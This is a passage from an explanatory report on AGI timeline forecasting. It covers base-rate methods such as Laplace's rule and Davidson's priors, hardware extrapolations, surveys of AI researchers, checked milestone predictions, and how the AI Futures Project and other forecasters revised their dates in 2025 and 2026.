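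They think memory does need a breakthrough, but one closer in size to the first reasoning models than to the transformer. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The straight line happens to reach 95% in August 2028, so the two methods nearly agree. But a model needs more than half the memory points to pass 95%, so Khoja's dates depend on when the memory breakthrough comes. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

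### Using only the elapsed time

Someone who distrusts all these percentages can still estimate the time to AGI from the fact that researchers have tried to build it for decades without succeeding. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely.

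For AGI, each year is a trial and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next year succeeds. The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

so the chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

This probability reaches 50% when *m* = *n* + 1, so the rule gives even odds that the wait will end within about as much time as has already passed.

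| Start of serious effort | Years of failure by 2026 | Chance of AGI within ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop, the usual founding date of AI | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 1990 | 36 | 21% | 2063 |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 40% | 2041 |

The rule doesn't specify which starting year to use. Choosing 2012 requires judging that everything before deep learning was a different enterprise, and the method was supposed to avoid such judgements about AI.

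Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) identifies a worse problem. Laplace's starting assumption gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years, or 99% confident if they had treated each month as a trial instead of each year.

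Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, which he chose by thinking about how often other ambitious technologies succeed. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting *N* = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred *N* = 300, and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. After 64 years of failure, *N* = 300 gives a 16/379, or 4%, probability of AGI in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20%.

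With *N* = 300, the failures so far lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start, unless they have other evidence, such as a view of how far away it is.

Counting years may also be the wrong approach, since far more people work on AI in one year now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, counting each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and then did the same with the computing power used for the largest systems. The 16 years to 2036 are only a quarter as long as the 64 before them, but they contain a much larger share of the growth in researchers and computing power.

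| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures are chances of AGI by 2036. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He gave each kind of trial a weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He says he set the weights by intuition.

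Critics object that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues it does little harm. He compared his model with ones in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances of success in the early years, but after a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, because nobody knows how many steps are left.

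The method's neglect of other evidence is much harder to defend. It takes account only of whether AGI arrived in a given year of research, so the years that produced ChatGPT, the Olympiad medals and the agents of 2026 count as failures, just like a year in which nothing happened. With calendar years as the unit and *N* = 300, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% in 2020 to 10/379, or 2.6%, in 2026. Hardly anyone who watched those six years would say that they made AGI by 2036 less likely.

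Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and he doesn't seem to have published a revised figure. In 2023 he turned to a different kind of model, which starts from the computing power AGI might need and allows AI to speed up its own development.

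## What forecasters have predicted and how they have fared

Most published dates for AGI come from people's judgement, sometimes supported by a calculation. People have been making such forecasts for over sixty years, so some can now be checked. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not, and AI's best-known products were expert systems.

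### "Always 20 years away"

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) tested the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away against 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, a clear cluster, but most fell outside that range. Experts' dates looked much like amateurs' dates, so expertise didn't seem to help. The paper found no support for another joke, that people expect AI to arrive just before they would otherwise die.

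A date that stays 20 years away isn't necessarily foolish. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The chance of still waiting after 20 years is

$$0.966^{20}\approx0.5$$

If the discovery hasn't come a year later, the even-odds date is again 20 years away. Someone who had repeated this forecast every year since 1950 would have been consistent, though their 1950 forecast implied only a 7% chance that the wait would last until 2026.

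### Dates based on hardware

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to do better by estimating how much computing power the brain has and when a cheap computer would match it. In a 1998 essay Moravec started with the retina, whose work he thought a computer could do with a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

$$10^{9}\times10^{5}=10^{14}\text{ instructions a second}$$

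Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), counted 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

$$10^{11}\times10^{3}\times200=2\times10^{16}\text{ calculations a second}$$

Moravec expected affordable machines with the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s, and robots with human-level intelligence around 2040. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2019 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, the deadline in his bet with Mitch Kapor.

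Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A $1,000 graphics card in 2025 could do about 5 × 10^13 operations a second at standard precision, half what he predicted. Kurzweil's was much too early, since cards at that price in 2019 were more than a thousand times slower than he predicted.

AI progress has depended more on data centres, where developers train one model for millions of people, than on the cheap computers Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would take about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training. The price of a home computer was therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Kurzweil's date of 2029 still looks possible, but if it proves right, his hardware calculation will explain little of that success.

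### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people to the third and largest survey. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

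Survey respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, assuming science continues without major disruption. Each person gives three estimates, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The researchers fit a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates and average the curves. The table gives the year in which the average reaches 50%.

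| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (every task) | All occupations automatable | Years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 |

The answers in the third and fourth columns have always been more than 50 years apart, though they should be almost the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Both questions were about whether automation was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

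Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't explain it. Some respondents may have been thinking of adoption despite the instructions, or may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned "occupations". The jobs question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and respondents had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult case may have led them to give later dates. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 responses), which now seem unlikely to be among the last automated.

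Another change of wording had a large effect. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight, but nobody knows which is more accurate.

The exact years, 2042 and 2098, therefore deserve little trust. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stays nearly the same, and both dates have moved much earlier since 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in earlier surveys, but this doesn't seem to have affected the answers much.

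A survey that changed the definition supports this caution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so it should come sooner. But the answer was 2060, while the same analysis of 2016 data for the harder definition gave 2058. Respondents seem to have given a date for something like "human-level AI" without paying much attention to the details.

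People who answer the surveys may also differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field. But Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. Staff at these companies have seen the newest models, and many expect faster progress.

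### Milestones that people can check

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed. The table uses the median years from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), which reported the first survey's results. I have shortened the task descriptions, and the dates of achievement are debatable where the original wording is strict.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
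|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: people still won that year |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet in November 2026 |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | About 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
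| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 |

DeepSeek's model took the December 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. Solutions were online by the time the company reported the result, so it is a less reliable test than a live competition. General models also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had given that result an 8.6% chance by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, had given it 2.3%.

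A good forecaster expects half of events to come before the median date and half after, so a median forecast isn't wrong just because the event comes early or late. But the misses have a pattern, with forecasters much too pessimistic about mathematics, somewhat too pessimistic about writing and code, and too optimistic about folding laundry. Because the errors were in both directions, making every forecast earlier by the same amount would be the wrong correction.

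Zhang and colleagues found that respondents did change their forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. The original 2016 report gave 2049 for the same task, so the method of combining answers can by itself shift a date by a decade.

In 2023, forecasters still expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these, and if the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge survives checking, the 27-year forecast will have been too long by about 24 years.

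The forecasts for individual tasks also cast some doubt on the large shift in the HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year, while the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for tasks only a few years away can't move earlier by as many years, but the expected time to HLMI fell by about a third, compared with perhaps a tenth for a typical task. ChatGPT may have made respondents feel that AGI was closer in general, without changing their forecasts for specific tasks as much.

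### Current forecasts and their definitions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human team in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and so automate all office work.

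Scott Alexander, who won the bet about image models, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks there's an even chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives.

Metaculus runs two questions, each with its own list of tests. A "weakly general" system must pass a short Turing test and a school exam, solve language puzzles and play an old video game. The tests for the "first general" system include a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and the assembly of a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists to agree that this has happened. The panel's dates below come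 from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | When asked | What has to happen | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | July 2026 | Four tests, all on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | July 2026 | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
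| Alexander | Undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts give even odds of AGI by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%, and their overall even-odds date is later than 2050.

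Definitions explain some of this spread, but not the gap between the first row and the last. Lifland's team gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts by the end of 2027. The institute's experts give about the same chance that AI will meet an easier standard, beating a 90th-percentile professional, by 2050. Even allowing for the evidence that came out between spring and November, the two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress.

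The same panel was asked about AI progress by 2030, in the form of what share of panellists would later pick each scenario as the closest match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, with AI that compresses years of research into weeks, and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports these figures as the chances of each scenario, which a reader objected misdescribes the answers. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid.

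The experts also disagree with one another, which a median forecast does not show. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

Some prominent sceptics object to extrapolating from recent progress and don't offer a date. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in September 2026 that large language models aren't a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he's right, we can learn little about when AGI will come by extrapolating their progress. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, because he thinks developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they have.

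At the other extreme, some people say AGI already exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted at this when GPT-6 Astra came out, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

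This definition is much looser than that of HLMI. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have held both views, so people who think today's methods are insufficient don't always expect a long wait.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo's group has published its forecasts often enough to show why they changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group thought this was somewhat faster than the likely pace. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and others in the group had later dates.

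The predicted dates then moved later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Two months earlier, Karpathy had given his estimate of a decade, so expecting a longer wait was common at the time.

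Coding agents reversed the trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements had led him to shorten his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a good part of the change came from a judgement about how much ability would be enough, which nobody can measure yet.

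In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

Then in November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the extra speed. If the measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's contribution alone brings it to

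$$1+0.8\times0.9\approx1.7$$

times the old pace. The group's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending Anthropic's own ratings of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group also ran its old model with many settings and kept only the runs that reached the 1.7-fold speed-up on time. The median date from those runs is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a slower speed-up in May.

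These results all rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. Filtering the old model is especially risky. If fewer than one run in 25 matched the evidence, the model probably had something wrong with it, and the runs that did match may have done so by luck. The group says its search for the mistake is still preliminary. Ramez Naam's figures show much slower progress on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google than on the benchmarks, which is another reason to doubt a date as early as 2027.

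Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that people who sharply changed their predicted dates in November were mostly making up for not having taken the companies' statements seriously earlier. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

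### Whether to move the dates again

If forecasts keep moving earlier, it's tempting to assume that they will do so again and to correct for it now. There is a sound principle behind this. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

$$P_{\text{today}}=\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{later}}]$$

Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance but is sure they will say 50% next year should say 50% now. Mowshowitz's complaint about November is partly the same, since anyone who believed Anthropic's earlier figure could have predicted the direction of METR's.

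The AI Impacts date has moved earlier three times in a row, but that doesn't prove that the next change is predictable. The first move was only one year over a six-year period. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Recent forecasts have also reversed direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so extrapolating from the 2025 changes would have been wrong about 2026. Zhang's team recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey in 2019 and found that their date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. That change could be chance in such a small group, and the large shift after 2022 was in the opposite direction, towards earlier dates.

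Extrapolating from the four surveys gives unstable results because the answer depends on which survey is the starting point. If the forecast date kept moving at the same rate as it has since 2016, it would match the current date in 2030. Using the change since 2022 gives the end of 2026, and using the change since 2023 gives early 2028.

There are better reasons to correct particular forecasts. The respondents who gave 2042 answered in December 2024, before the mathematics medals and before coding agents worked well. They would probably give an earlier date now. The milestone record also justifies earlier dates for mathematics and programming, where people have repeatedly underestimated AI. It doesn't justify the same change for household robots, so it has less effect on the date for HLMI, which requires both intellectual and physical skills.
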